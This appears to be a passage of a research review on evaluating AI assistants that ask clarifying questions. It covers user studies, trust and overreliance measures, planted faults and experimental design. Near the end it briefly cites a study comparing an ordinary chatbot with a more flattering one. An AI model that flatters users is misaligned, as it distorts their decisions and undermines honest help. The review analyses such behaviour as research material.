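Search engines let users click an answer to a clarifying question, while language-model assistants usually expect them to type one. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested such an assistant at Google. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, to ask for details about a person's health concern, and compared it with the ordinary version. In the main experiment, 130 people in the United States discussed a health question of their own with each assistant for at least three minutes, in random order. The assistant trained to ask for details included some kind of question in 96% of its first replies, compared with about 10% for the ordinary version.

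People rated each assistant right after using it and compared the two directly at the end.

| | Rated separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Asking assistant better | Asking assistant better |
| Relevance of its questions | Asking assistant better | Asking assistant better |
| Tailoring to the person's situation | Asking assistant better | Asking assistant better |
| Understanding of the person's goal | Asking assistant better | Asking assistant better |
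| Efficiency | Asking assistant better | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
| Choice for a future topic | Not asked | No clear preference |

The paper's introduction says that people preferred the asking assistant for efficiency, but this holds only for the separate ratings. Conversations with it were longer, at 4.5 turns compared with 3.7, and the difference was larger for questions about the cause of symptoms (5.0 compared with 3.3). People may call an assistant efficient because each turn seems to bring them closer to an answer, even if there are more turns. Evaluators who want to know how long conversations take should therefore time them rather than rely on efficiency ratings.

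The last row is the most important for a developer, because a person choosing an assistant for next time has to weigh the better answers against the work of getting them. The 130 people showed no clear preference between the two assistants. This result supports the assistant that asked questions much less strongly than the helpfulness ratings do, though it doesn't prove that the two were equally good. The relevance rating is also weak evidence, because the ordinary assistant asked almost no questions and so had little chance to score well on their relevance.

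The layout differed too. The asking assistant put its current best answer in a separate column beside the conversation, so people could read an answer without first replying to a question. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that their results combine the effects of the questions and the layout.

In one of their earlier interview studies, six participants preferred an assistant that asked questions and three preferred the ordinary one, but only one in ten directly answered any of the questions. Some hadn't noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical questions to think about. What these people liked about the assistant was therefore mostly not the effect of their answers. Before attributing a good rating to the questions, evaluators should check how many users answered them.

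### Documents with and without answers

Tix looked more directly at the result of asking questions. In her experiments, people requested a short document, such as a letter or a report, and the assistant always asked three questions. It then wrote one version using their answers and one from the original request alone, without telling people which was which.

In a pilot study, eight people read two versions of a document one after the other and rated each on three scales from 1 to 5. The average ratings were almost identical, but most ratings were a 4, which left little room to show a difference. Several people told Tix that they preferred the version with the answers, and some said they would have rated the first document lower if they had seen the second one first.

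Tix therefore showed the documents side by side in the full study and asked people to choose between them. The 65 participants compared 71 pairs from three models that are now old. They could then refine both documents with further instructions and choose again, which they did for 36 pairs.

| | Version with answers | Version without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 41 | 25 | 5 |
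| More useful as it stands | 40 | 22 | 9 |
| Preferred overall, after refining | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| More useful, after refining | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Tix reports p-values of 0.028 and 0.016 for the first two rows, so chance alone would rarely produce such a lead. These p-values seem to be one-sided, meaning they measure only the chance of a lead in the expected direction. A standard two-sided test that leaves out people with no preference gives about 0.06 for overall preference and 0.03 for usefulness. The evidence that answers improved the first draft is reasonable but not strong.

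Neither lead was significant after refining. This is partly because there were only half as many pairs, but the lead in usefulness also shrank to a single document, which fits the point that questions help less when users can easily correct the result. With GPT-4, however, people still preferred the version with answers overall (p = 0.048). Tix notes that everyone had already read the questions, which may have helped them write better instructions for refining the version without answers.

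Participants' opinions of the questions were more favourable than their choices. In the exit survey, 75% agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways, and only a minority found answering them annoying. Several said the questions were valuable regardless of how the document turned out. People in the pilot saw no such value in requests for simple facts, such as their organisation's name, because they could fill those in afterwards. A rating of the question's helpfulness will include this benefit to the user's thinking, which a rating of the document may miss.

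### Why the ratings may be too kind

An assistant that asks questions was new to most people in these studies, and they may have enjoyed it just for that reason. The 130 people in the health study used each assistant once. In Tix's study, occasional AI users preferred the version with answers more strongly than regular users did, and regular users favoured the other version once they had refined both. Novelty would produce this difference, but regular users may also write better requests and so need questions less. Tix considers her groups too small for firm conclusions. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by having people use an assistant for several weeks and comparing their first ratings with their last.

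Politeness can also raise ratings, especially when the person who built the assistant is in the room. Tix watched her pilot participants work, in person or by video, and they were enthusiastic about the system, but their ratings showed no advantage for it. Her full study was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to be polite, although one university class received extra credit for taking part. Politeness distorts a comparison less if participants don't know which assistant the researchers hope will do better. The health study hid this from participants, but they could probably guess that the assistant with the unusual layout was the new one.

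The effort people put into their answers is harder to deal with. Someone who has spent five minutes describing a friend's illness may rate the resulting letter more highly because they want to believe the time was well spent. They may also resent a letter that leaves their answers out. One of Tix's participants complained that the version written without their answers took too little account of what they had said. Someone using an assistant that never asks questions would have no such complaint, so the comparison was probably unfair to the version without answers.

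This design also leaves out the time and effort of answering. People compared the two documents after they had already answered the questions, so their choices show whether the answers improved the document but not whether the improvement was worth the effort. A choice experiment, in which people decide beforehand whether to answer questions for their next document, would test that better. The effort of answering may also have made participants prefer the document that used their answers. To check for this, an evaluator could show both documents to people who know what the letter is for but never answered a question. If they see much less difference than the participants did, part of the original preference probably came from the work of answering.

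High ratings also don't show whether the document is correct, and a user who is pleased with the questions may check it less carefully.

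## Measuring trust and reliance after a clarifying exchange

Careless checking does no harm when the assistant is right, so a study that uses only correct answers can't detect it. Evaluators also need to observe what users do with faulty answers. Trust ratings can't replace this observation, since a user may distrust an assistant and still accept its booking because the train leaves in ten minutes.

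### Why more trust is not the aim

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, explain that trust should match what a system can do. People who trust a system too much become complacent, and those who trust it too little miss out on its benefits. If clarifying questions raise trust, the increase helps only users who trusted the assistant too little before.

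Trust ratings don't show which users rely on an assistant appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice, points out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that whether reliance is appropriate also depends on the accuracy of the advice and on the task, neither of which can be inferred from a user's attitude.

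Trust ratings are still worth collecting, since they may help predict whether people will use the assistant again. The most common questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 items, such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system is dependable". Users rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). McGrath and colleagues shortened it to three items, which cover whether users are confident in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it.

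To test the short version, McGrath and colleagues had people read about an assistant that recommends phone plans. In one description, the last plan it recommended had poor reception and too little data, and the user was stuck with it for six months. In the other, the user was happy with the plan. The average trust score was 2.7 for the bad assistant and 5.2 for the good one. This shows that the scale can distinguish a good assistant from a terrible one, but not that it can detect a much smaller change, such as adding two clarifying questions. They also compared the scores only with people's stated intention to follow the advice, not with what people did.

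### Planting errors

Reliance can go right or wrong in two ways each:

| | User accepts the output | User changes or rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Faulty output | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Evaluators need separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same point about desirable and undesirable outputs. A user who accepts everything is always right to accept when the output is correct and always wrong to when it is incorrect. A single acceptance rate can't distinguish this user from one who saw only correct output and accepted all of it.

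To fill in the table, researchers have to know which outputs are faulty. Natural errors may be rare and researchers can miss them, so they usually plant their own. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a language model's responses and measured how much of it reached participants' final submissions. This method works well for longer tasks, where users rarely accept or reject a whole response.

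A user who accepts a correct answer may have reached the same answer without the assistant. To separate influence from coincidence, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide once before they saw the advice and again afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right:

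Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / all cases of a wrong first answer and correct advice

Relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / all cases of a correct first answer and wrong advice

If 40 people start with a wrong answer and see correct advice, and 30 of them switch to the correct answer, relative AI reliance is 75%. If 20 others start with the correct answer and see wrong advice, and 12 keep their answer, relative self-reliance is 60%.

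These measures suit a yes/no question better than a clarifying exchange. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a trip usually has no plan yet. If a study made them write one before seeing the assistant's, they would study the requirements closely and probably notice more errors in the assistant's plan. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a comparison group that receives the same kinds of response without questions.

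Researchers also have to choose errors of the right difficulty, because an error that nobody finds can't show a difference between two assistants. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, 21 people each saw one response that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. The researchers therefore planted only broken requirements in the main study, so it provides little evidence about factual errors, which users seem to miss with or without clarifying questions.

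### What people accepted after answering questions

*Is That Clear?* is the most direct test of how clarifying questions affect reliance. Its 180 participants each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half got a response straight away, and the other half answered two questions first.

Each response had one paragraph for each of the decision's three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. For the lock, one part required installation within a week and left open whether the user would install it or hire someone. One of the three responses met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. A faulty paragraph might fit the user's preference for installing the lock themselves but mention that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. For the New York trip, one faulty response recommended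 a room at $339 plus a mandatory $45 fee, which exceeded the $360 limit.

The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find every fault without opening a source. After reading a response, they either accepted it unchanged or selected paragraphs and wrote a request to change them.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent reviewing the response | 81 | 55 |
| Seconds spent on the decision page | 81 | 60 |
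| Responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty paragraphs left unchanged | 57% | 66% |
| Faults named in a request | 38% | 30% |
| Confidence in using the response unchanged (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 |

The differences in faulty paragraphs and named faults could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. People who answered questions also opened sources for fewer responses (37% compared with 46%), but this difference could also be due to chance.

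The share of whole responses that people accept understates how many faults they leave in place. When the assistant asked no questions, people accepted 39% of the faulty responses unchanged, but they left the faulty paragraph alone in 57%. In the 18% that make up the difference, they asked for a change elsewhere but missed or ignored the fault. An evaluator who counts every requested change as a successful rejection will therefore overestimate how careful users were.

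Each response was about 200 words, so 55 seconds is enough to read it once but leaves little time to compare it with the requirements. The time on the decision page includes time spent writing requests, and people who answered questions wrote fewer of them, so the review time is better evidence that they checked less. Neither figure includes the time spent answering the questions. People saved about 46 seconds per response across the two stages, so if each question took them 23 seconds to answer, they saved no time overall.

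### Faults in matters the assistant had asked about

The assistant asked about two of the three parts of each decision, and a fault could be in one of those parts or in the third. Each of the 18 planted faults appeared equally often in both positions, so differences in difficulty between faults can't explain the results.

| | No questions | Fault in a part the assistant asked about | Fault in the other part |
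|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Faulty paragraphs left unchanged | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Faults named in a request | 38% | 23% | 37% |

People caught faults in the parts the assistant had not asked about about as often as the group that got no questions, even though they spent less time reviewing the response. Almost all the extra acceptance came from parts the assistant had asked about. Each of the last two columns covers only 90 responses, but the difference between them is significant on all three measures.

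This result is awkward for designers, because an assistant should ask about the parts of a task where a mistake matters most. If it asks how a patient prefers to take a medicine, the patient may be less likely to notice that the dose is wrong.

### What people said about their trust

The ratings were much more favourable. People who answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and were more satisfied with it (5.3 compared with 4.9). They also felt less need to double-check its plans (5.1 compared with 5.7).

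Participants' trust did not rise significantly on any of the three items of the short Trust in Automation Scale. However, 81% of those who had answered questions said, when asked, that doing so made them trust the final response more.

These two results may be compatible, because the scale is about the assistant and the other item is about its response. People's confidence in using the response unchanged rose from 61 to 68, which fits what the 81% said. The study could also have been too small to detect a modest increase in trust.

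Even so, the 81% is poor evidence of an effect. To answer the item accurately, people would have to know how much they would have trusted a response they never saw, from an assistant that asked no clarifying questions. The item is also leading, and agreeing with it is polite. As with helpfulness, evaluators should give both groups the same items, with separate items for trust in the assistant and trust in the response.

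People are also unreliable judges of their own checking. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI, yet participants accepted nearly half of the faulty responses unchanged. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each fault and asked people whether they had noticed it. When people said they had noticed the fault, they had still left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Some may have noticed it and chosen to accept it, while others may have recognised it only after hearing the explanation. When people said they had only suspected a problem, they had left the paragraph unchanged 90% of the time, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing.

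Other evidence on trust is more positive. According to *Is That Clear?*, a study of when assistants should ask, *Ask Before or After?* (Jung, Ho and colleagues, 2026), found that clarifying questions can increase trust and confidence but may demand more mental effort. In *Is That Clear?*, only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that answering took extra effort, probably because each question offered just two options. Neither result shows whether the added trust or confidence was deserved.

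### Overreliance or saved effort

The rise in accepted faults looks like plain overreliance until one sets it beside the correct responses. A simple measure of how well people tell the two apart is:

Discrimination = acceptance of correct responses − acceptance of faulty responses

Without questions, people accepted 61% of correct responses and 39% of faulty ones, a difference of 22 percentage points. With questions, they accepted 76% and 52%, a difference of 24 points. They became more willing to accept any response, but were about as good as before at telling correct from faulty. Psychologists who study detection often convert percentages to positions on a normal curve before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. The resulting measure, d′, is 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, which supports the same conclusion.

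The estimate is imprecise. If every response counts as independent evidence, the 95% interval for the change in discrimination runs from about −15 to +19 points. The average also combines topics with different results. With questions, discrimination was 16 points for faults in the parts the assistant had asked about, but 33 points for faults in the other part.

Some of the extra acceptance is a real benefit. Without questions, the assistant chose between the open options at random, so people had good reason to change even a response that met every requirement. Change requests based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11% of responses when the assistant asked questions. Because such requests can be reasonable, the researchers did not label every request to change a correct response as underreliance.

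The same reasoning applies to the faulty responses. Without questions, people requested changes to 61% of them and named the fault in 38%. In the other 23%, they wanted something else changed or did not identify the fault. With questions, people requested changes to 48%, naming the fault in 30% and making another kind of request in 18%. Of the 13-point rise in accepted faulty responses, about 8 points came from people naming fewer faults and 5 from people having fewer other changes to request.

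The clarifying questions therefore seem to have both saved people effort and led them to rely too much on the assistant. People spent less time on the whole response and had fewer preferences to correct, which is mostly a gain, but they also missed more faults in the parts they had discussed with the assistant.

### How often the assistant is wrong

Two-thirds of the responses in the experiment were faulty, far more than most people would tolerate. With a better assistant, users would see more correct responses, so the gains from asking would count for more. The table applies the study's acceptance rates to 1,000 responses. It counts every change to a correct response as unnecessary, which overstates the benefit of the questions if users had good reasons for some of those changes.

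| Share of responses that are faulty | Changes to correct responses avoided by asking | Extra faulty responses accepted | Break-even harm of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 147 | 2.6 | 57 |
| 10% | 135 | 13 | 10 |
| 50% | 75 | 65 | 1.2 |
| 67% | 50 | 87 | 0.6 |

The last column shows how many unnecessary changes one accepted fault would have to equal in harm for the gains and losses to cancel out. Suppose an unnecessary change takes a user one minute and an accepted fault takes 20 minutes to put right. Asking is then worthwhile if the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, but not if it is wrong 10% of the time. (These figures leave out the effort of answering the questions.)

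The calculation assumes that people accept faulty responses at the same rate however rare errors are. People who seldom see an error will probably check less, so the first two rows could understate the number of faults accepted.

It also assumes that asking doesn't change how often the assistant is wrong. The experiment kept the number of faults equal in both groups, which was necessary to measure reliance but excludes one of the main reasons to ask, which is to reduce errors. People accepted 52% of faulty responses when the assistant asked questions and 39% when it didn't, so asking would have to cut the share of faulty responses by a quarter, for example from 10% to 7.5%, to keep the number of accepted faults the same. Clarifying questions could easily prevent that many errors about what the user wants, but they are less likely to prevent faults like those in the study, where the user had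 already stated the requirement.

Users might learn to check more after a few bad experiences, but only if they find out about the errors. Participants in *Is That Clear?* learned about the faults only at the end. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people answered questions and then received advice from a language model. From the first trial, people relied heavily on the advice, and their reliance fell only when they received feedback about the model's failures. Even with feedback, a consistently unhelpful model persuaded people 61% of the time when they had not been confident in their own answer. This fell to 21%, which was not clearly above chance, only when people had both received feedback and been confident in their initial answer.

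Someone who orders the lock will find out about the late bracket, but someone who books a slightly worse hotel may never notice. An evaluator therefore can't assume that overreliance will wear off with use, especially when the errors are hard to see.

### Three explanations

The researchers offer three explanations for why people checked less after answering questions. One is that answering a question made people feel the matter was settled, as when two people establish common ground. Someone who tells the assistant that they want to install the lock themselves, and then sees that preference in the response, may feel that the installation needs no more thought. But the response could still miss the deadline, since reflecting the preference shows only that the assistant understood it.

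Another explanation is that the paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about suited people better. Those paragraphs followed the user's own choice, while the remaining paragraph followed a random one. People may skim a paragraph that gives them what they wanted and look harder at one that doesn't. This would also explain why they accepted more faults in the topics they had discussed, so a different experiment is needed to separate this effect from the feeling that those topics were settled.

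The third is familiarity. People had already thought about two of the topics when they answered the questions, so they could read those paragraphs faster, which probably accounts for some of the saved time. But faster reading alone doesn't explain why people felt less need to double-check or accepted more faults in the topics they knew best.

The ratings slightly favour the feeling of settlement as the explanation. People who answered questions reported having fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of, although everyone had the same number. A better-fitting paragraph wouldn't obviously cause this. Their general trust in the assistant also showed no clear rise, which suggests that they saw this task as more complete rather than the assistant as more capable. The researchers think that both explanations play a part. In their view, personalisation explains where the extra acceptance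 occurred, and the feeling of settlement explains why people checked the whole response less. This is plausible, but the ratings are rather indirect evidence for it.

### When the assistant admits uncertainty

When an assistant asks a clarifying question, it admits that it doesn't know something. This might make people more careful, as other admissions of uncertainty sometimes do.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes/no questions about medicine. Some saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". People could also follow links or search the internet themselves.

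Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a similar experiment with 192 people but displayed the uncertainty visually. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted.

The table shows how often people agreed with correct and wrong answers in the two experiments.

| Study and display | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination (points) |
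|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no uncertainty | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 |
| "It's not clear, but" | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, no uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

With the first-person phrase, people agreed with far fewer wrong answers and no fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. The impersonal phrase had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues had assigned the phrases to answers at random, so "I'm not sure" didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. It probably helped by making people check. People in the first-person group reported using their own internet search for 34% of the answers with the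 phrase and 23% of those without it.

Highlighted words affected people more like clarifying questions did. They raised agreement with correct and wrong answers by almost the same amount, so discrimination stayed about the same. The scores for each step made people less likely to click on links (32% compared with 56%) or search the web (25% compared with 34%), perhaps because the steps seemed to have been checked already. None of the three displays improved accuracy. The whole-answer score appears to have reduced discrimination, but Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between displays in how much correctness affected agreement.

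Trust ratings would have been a poor guide to these effects. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the first-person phrase did not change how trustworthy people believed the system was (3.9 out of 5 in both groups), but it lowered their stated willingness to use it from 3.25 to 2.91. A company choosing the version with the highest ratings would have rejected the one that helped people most. In the experiment with visual displays, people's confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between groups, even though their agreement and checking did.

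Even inaccurate signals of trustworthiness can also affect people. In research on AI search, Aral (2025) reports that links and citations increased trust even when they were incorrect or made up. Highlighting the system's confidence made people less willing to trust and share the results, whether that confidence was high or low.

A clarifying question differs from all of these warnings because it expresses doubt about what the user wants, and the user's reply removes that doubt. The assistant then gives a response that sounds certain. An answer that begins with "I'm not sure, but" still expresses doubt, which can prompt someone to check it. An assistant could ask its questions first and then state in its response what it has not verified. Neither these experiments nor *Is That Clear?* tested that combination.

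### Ways to keep people checking

*Is That Clear?* suggests three remedies but does not test them. The assistant could show what the exchange has settled and what remains open. For example, it could say that it followed the user's preference for installing the lock but has not checked the delivery date. The researchers warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people check even less. The experiment with scores for each step supports this worry, since a detailed display of uncertainty reduced people's own checking.

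The assistant could also check its own work more thoroughly on the topics it has asked about, because users are least likely to catch errors there. This takes no extra effort from the user and is probably the safest of the three. It won't help with errors the assistant can't recognise.

Finally, the assistant could ask another question after its response, such as whether the proposed schedule meets the user's deadline. Researchers call interventions that make people stop and think "cognitive forcing". Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that have improved reliance in experiments, and list displays of AI uncertainty as having no effect. But each question gives the user more to read and answer, so an assistant should save them for decisions where an error would be serious.

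Any test of these remedies has to include correct responses as well as faulty ones. An assistant that makes people suspicious of everything will also lead them to accept fewer faults, but they will waste time changing plans that were already right.

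## Designing a user study that isolates the effect of asking

Many studies so far have changed several things at once. Google's assistant that asked questions also had a different layout, and in *Is That Clear?* the people who answered questions also got responses that suited them better. Such studies can show that one product does better than another, but not that its questions are the reason. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of the questions has to design the study to do so, starting with the choice of comparator.

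### Choosing the comparator

Suppose a user writes "plan a weekend in Lisbon". An assistant that doesn't ask questions first still has several options.

| Alternative to asking first | What the user gets | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | A plan based on silent guesses | Whether asking is better than guessing |
| Answer and state assumptions | A plan that begins "I assumed you want a quiet hotel" | Whether answering a question is easier than correcting a guess |
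| Offer several answers | A quiet plan and a lively one | Whether describing a preference is easier than recognising it |
| Answer, then ask | A plan followed by questions | Whether the questions need to come before the answer |
| Give a form at the start | A fixed list of questions | Whether the assistant chooses better questions than a fixed list |

Many studies compare asking only with guessing silently, which makes asking look better than it is. The assistant that guesses has less information, and its user can't see where it guessed. Asking could easily beat silent guessing and still be worse than stating the assumptions in a line, which takes a few seconds to read and needs no reply if the guesses are right. The comparison favors asking even more if the study ends with the first answer, because the user can't correct a wrong guess.

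In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show how much that chance matters. They gave ambiguous requests to two versions of GPT-5.4. One had no instructions about ambiguity and usually answered at once, while the other had instructions to ask whenever it noticed an ambiguity. A simulated user answered questions and corrected wrong assumptions.

| Task | Correct in the end, no instructions | Correct in the end, told to ask | Turns, no instructions | Turns, told to ask |
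|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 63% | 60% | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Database queries | 66% | 62% | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Charts | 69% | 70% | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Answering at once was about as accurate as asking and took fewer turns. However, the simulated user noticed every wrong assumption and gave the exact correction, which real people often fail to do. The asking version was also crude. On factual questions, it asked again about points it had already raised or settled an average of 1.8 times per conversation. With instructions the researchers had refined by studying earlier mistakes, the model got 65% right in 2.1 turns. A fair study needs a good version of asking as well as a good alternative to compare it with.

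*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compares a system that asks a question before answering with a model that lists several interpretations and answers each one. The quality of the interpretations mattered more than which model wrote the answers. A user study comparing these two approaches should therefore give both the same list of interpretations. Otherwise, the results may only show which list was better.

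An early interview study by Sayres and colleagues provides a little evidence on whether an assistant should ask questions before or after answering. Ten people tried two assistants on their own symptoms. One answered immediately and then asked questions, and the other asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. Eight people preferred to be asked first, although those conversations took 4 to 16 turns instead of 2 to 6. An interview study of ten people can't settle which order is better, but the result is a good reason to test both.

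A form at the start should use the same kind of question as the conversation. In *ProCompNav* (2026), an agent searched a building for an object that a simulated user had in mind. Replacing open-ended questions with yes/no questions cut the user's replies from 460 tokens (pieces of words) to 7.5, and the agent found the object about as often. If the form uses tick boxes and the assistant asks open-ended questions, the study will mostly measure the difference between ticking boxes and typing answers.

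People may also prefer to supply the details without being asked. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compared three ways to reply to an email: without AI, by writing a prompt, and by answering the AI's questions. People felt less agency and control when they answered questions than in either other condition. Judging by the published statistics, the study had only 12 participants, but the differences were large.

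Few evaluators have the resources to test every alternative. The two most useful are the product's current behavior and an answer with stated assumptions. Comparing against current behavior shows whether to change the product. An answer with stated assumptions is easy to build and probably the hardest alternative to beat.

### Separating the question from the information

A clarifying question gives the assistant information, but it also affects the user, who may feel understood or consider the matter settled. A study with four groups of participants can separate these effects.

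| | The answer fits the user's preferences | The answer ignores the user's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks | Ordinary asking assistant | Unused-answer group |
| The assistant doesn't ask | Yoked group | Ordinary guessing assistant |

Most studies, including *Is That Clear?*, compare only the ordinary asking assistant with the ordinary guessing assistant, which differ in both respects.

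The term "yoked" comes from research on learning. Researchers pair two animals, let one earn food by pressing a lever, and give the other the same food at the same moment whatever it does. Any difference between them must then come from control over the food. To study an assistant this way, the evaluator can survey everyone's travel preferences and pair people with the same preferences. One member of each pair answers the assistant's questions, and the other gets the same plan without being asked any. Both must complete the survey because it is itself a set of questions, and it should come a few days before the study so that people don't connect it with the plan.

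*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) used similar reasoning to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of how it was delivered. One group prepared for a negotiation with an interactive AI coach, and another read the same material in a static handbook.

The yoked group would help explain the main result of *Is That Clear?*, the 13-percentage-point rise in accepted faulty responses. If equally well-fitting responses raised acceptance by 10 points without any questions, only the other 3 would come from asking the questions. Designers could do little about the 10 points without making the responses worse.

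A cheaper version of the study omits the extra group and has the guessing assistant choose at random between the options. With two open preferences and two options for each, a quarter of its answers will fit both preferences by chance. The evaluator can identify these from the earlier survey and compare them with the asking assistant's answers. The guessing group has to be large, because the comparison excludes the other three-quarters of its answers.

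In the unused-answer group, the assistant asks questions and then ignores the replies. Pieritz, Khwaja and colleagues (2021) used a similar design with 218 people in *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps*. Some filled in a personality questionnaire and others chose which phone data to share. The researchers told both groups that the app would use this information to recommend activities, but it did not affect the recommendations. Another group heard nothing about personalisation and filled in a different questionnaire, so that everyone did a similar amount of work. A study of clarifying questions should also equalise the work, because otherwise the groups also differ in how tired they are.

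Believing that a system is personalised can be enough to change people's ratings of it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews experiments in which researchers described features that did not exist, such as a game that adapted to the player's performance. But a fake feature may also have a real effect. An earlier experiment found that a fake "popularity" slider raised people's satisfaction with a Twitter feed by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the idea with 762 people and estimated the effect of having a slider at about 0.13 points. They suggest that the original slider may have been useful because people in that experiment had to move it to see more than ten posts.

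Asking a question can help the user even if the assistant ignores the reply, for example by making them realise that they care about noise. But someone who asks for a quiet hotel and gets one above a nightclub will be annoyed at being ignored, and that annoyance will affect their ratings. A group whose replies are ignored is therefore useful only if people in it can't easily tell that the assistant ignored them.

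### Whether the deception is justified

The unused-answer group therefore depends on deceiving people. Under the American Psychological Association's 1982 rules, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle E*, researchers must determine whether the study's value justifies the deception, determine whether a method without deception is available, and give participants an explanation as soon as possible. Athabasca's *Principle H* adds that researchers should try to remove any misconceptions afterwards.

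Evaluators must look for another method before misleading participants, which rules out most uses of the unused-answer group. The ordinary asking group and the yoked group differ only in whether the assistant asked, and comparing them doesn't require misleading anyone about how the assistant uses their answers. The unused-answer group is necessary only if the evaluator wants to know how asking affects users when it doesn't improve the assistant's response. Even then, the consent form can say that some versions of the assistant don't use everything people tell them, without revealing which ones.

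Pieritz and colleagues argued that their deception was harmless because a trial had already shown that the activities in the app improved well-being. This is a good reason to think nobody got bad advice, but participants also gave personal information for a purpose that did not exist. Evaluators should let participants withdraw their data once they know the truth, and should never use this design when people bring their own medical or financial problems. The design is also unsuitable for a live product, where users haven't agreed to an experiment. Hsu and colleagues think fake controls on social media are rarely ethical.

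### Real needs and assigned ones

When the assistant asks about noise, a participant whose script says "you want a quiet hotel" copies the answer from the script instead of revealing a preference of their own. This is easier than working out what they want, and it removes the chance that the question will help them do so. Scripted participants are also never annoyed by a personal question or unsure of their answer.

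The one great advantage of scripts is that the evaluator knows the right answer. Sayres and colleagues let people bring their own health questions, so the ratings came from people who cared about the result, but the study couldn't measure whether the answers were right for them. Zou and colleagues told people to pick whichever of four prepared search tasks they felt most comfortable with. That probably made the tasks less artificial, but it didn't give anyone a real trip to plan.

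It usually works best for the evaluator to fix a few requirements, such as the budget and the dates, and let participants follow their own tastes in everything else. The fixed requirements let the evaluator plant faults and count them. A prize can give participants a reason to say what they really want. For example, one in 200 could win the weekend they planned.

### One version each or all of them

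An evaluator can give each person one version of the assistant or have everyone use all of them. Goodwin explains in *Control Problems in Experimental Research* that separate groups may not be equivalent, while people who use every version may be affected by the order. Random assignment makes separate groups similar on average. Order effects are harder to control when one version asks questions.

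Users learn from an assistant's questions what to include in a request. After an assistant has asked about budget and pace for one trip, the user will probably mention both in the next request. If the next assistant doesn't ask questions, it still benefits from the earlier ones, which makes asking look less useful than it is. Clearing the chatbot's memory between tasks, as in a study that *ExPerT* (2026) describes, doesn't prevent this carry-over, because the user still remembers the questions.

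People who see both versions may also guess the purpose of the study. In *How does a spontaneously speaking conversational agent affect user behavior?* (2022), the researchers gave each person only one of two voices because they expected people who heard both to work out which was new and behave more favourably towards it.

Having each participant use every version of the assistant works better when the versions look alike. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant made ten decisions in random order, some without AI, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to a more flattering one. The two chatbots differed only in their hidden instructions. People notice at once whether an assistant asks questions, so separate groups are safer for comparing an assistant that asks with one that doesn't. Having everyone use every version is better suited to comparing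 two wordings of the same question.

If people do use several versions, the evaluator should counterbalance the order, which means arranging it so that no version has an advantage from its position. With four versions, A to D, four orders are enough:

| Person | 1st task | 2nd task | 3rd task | 4th task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
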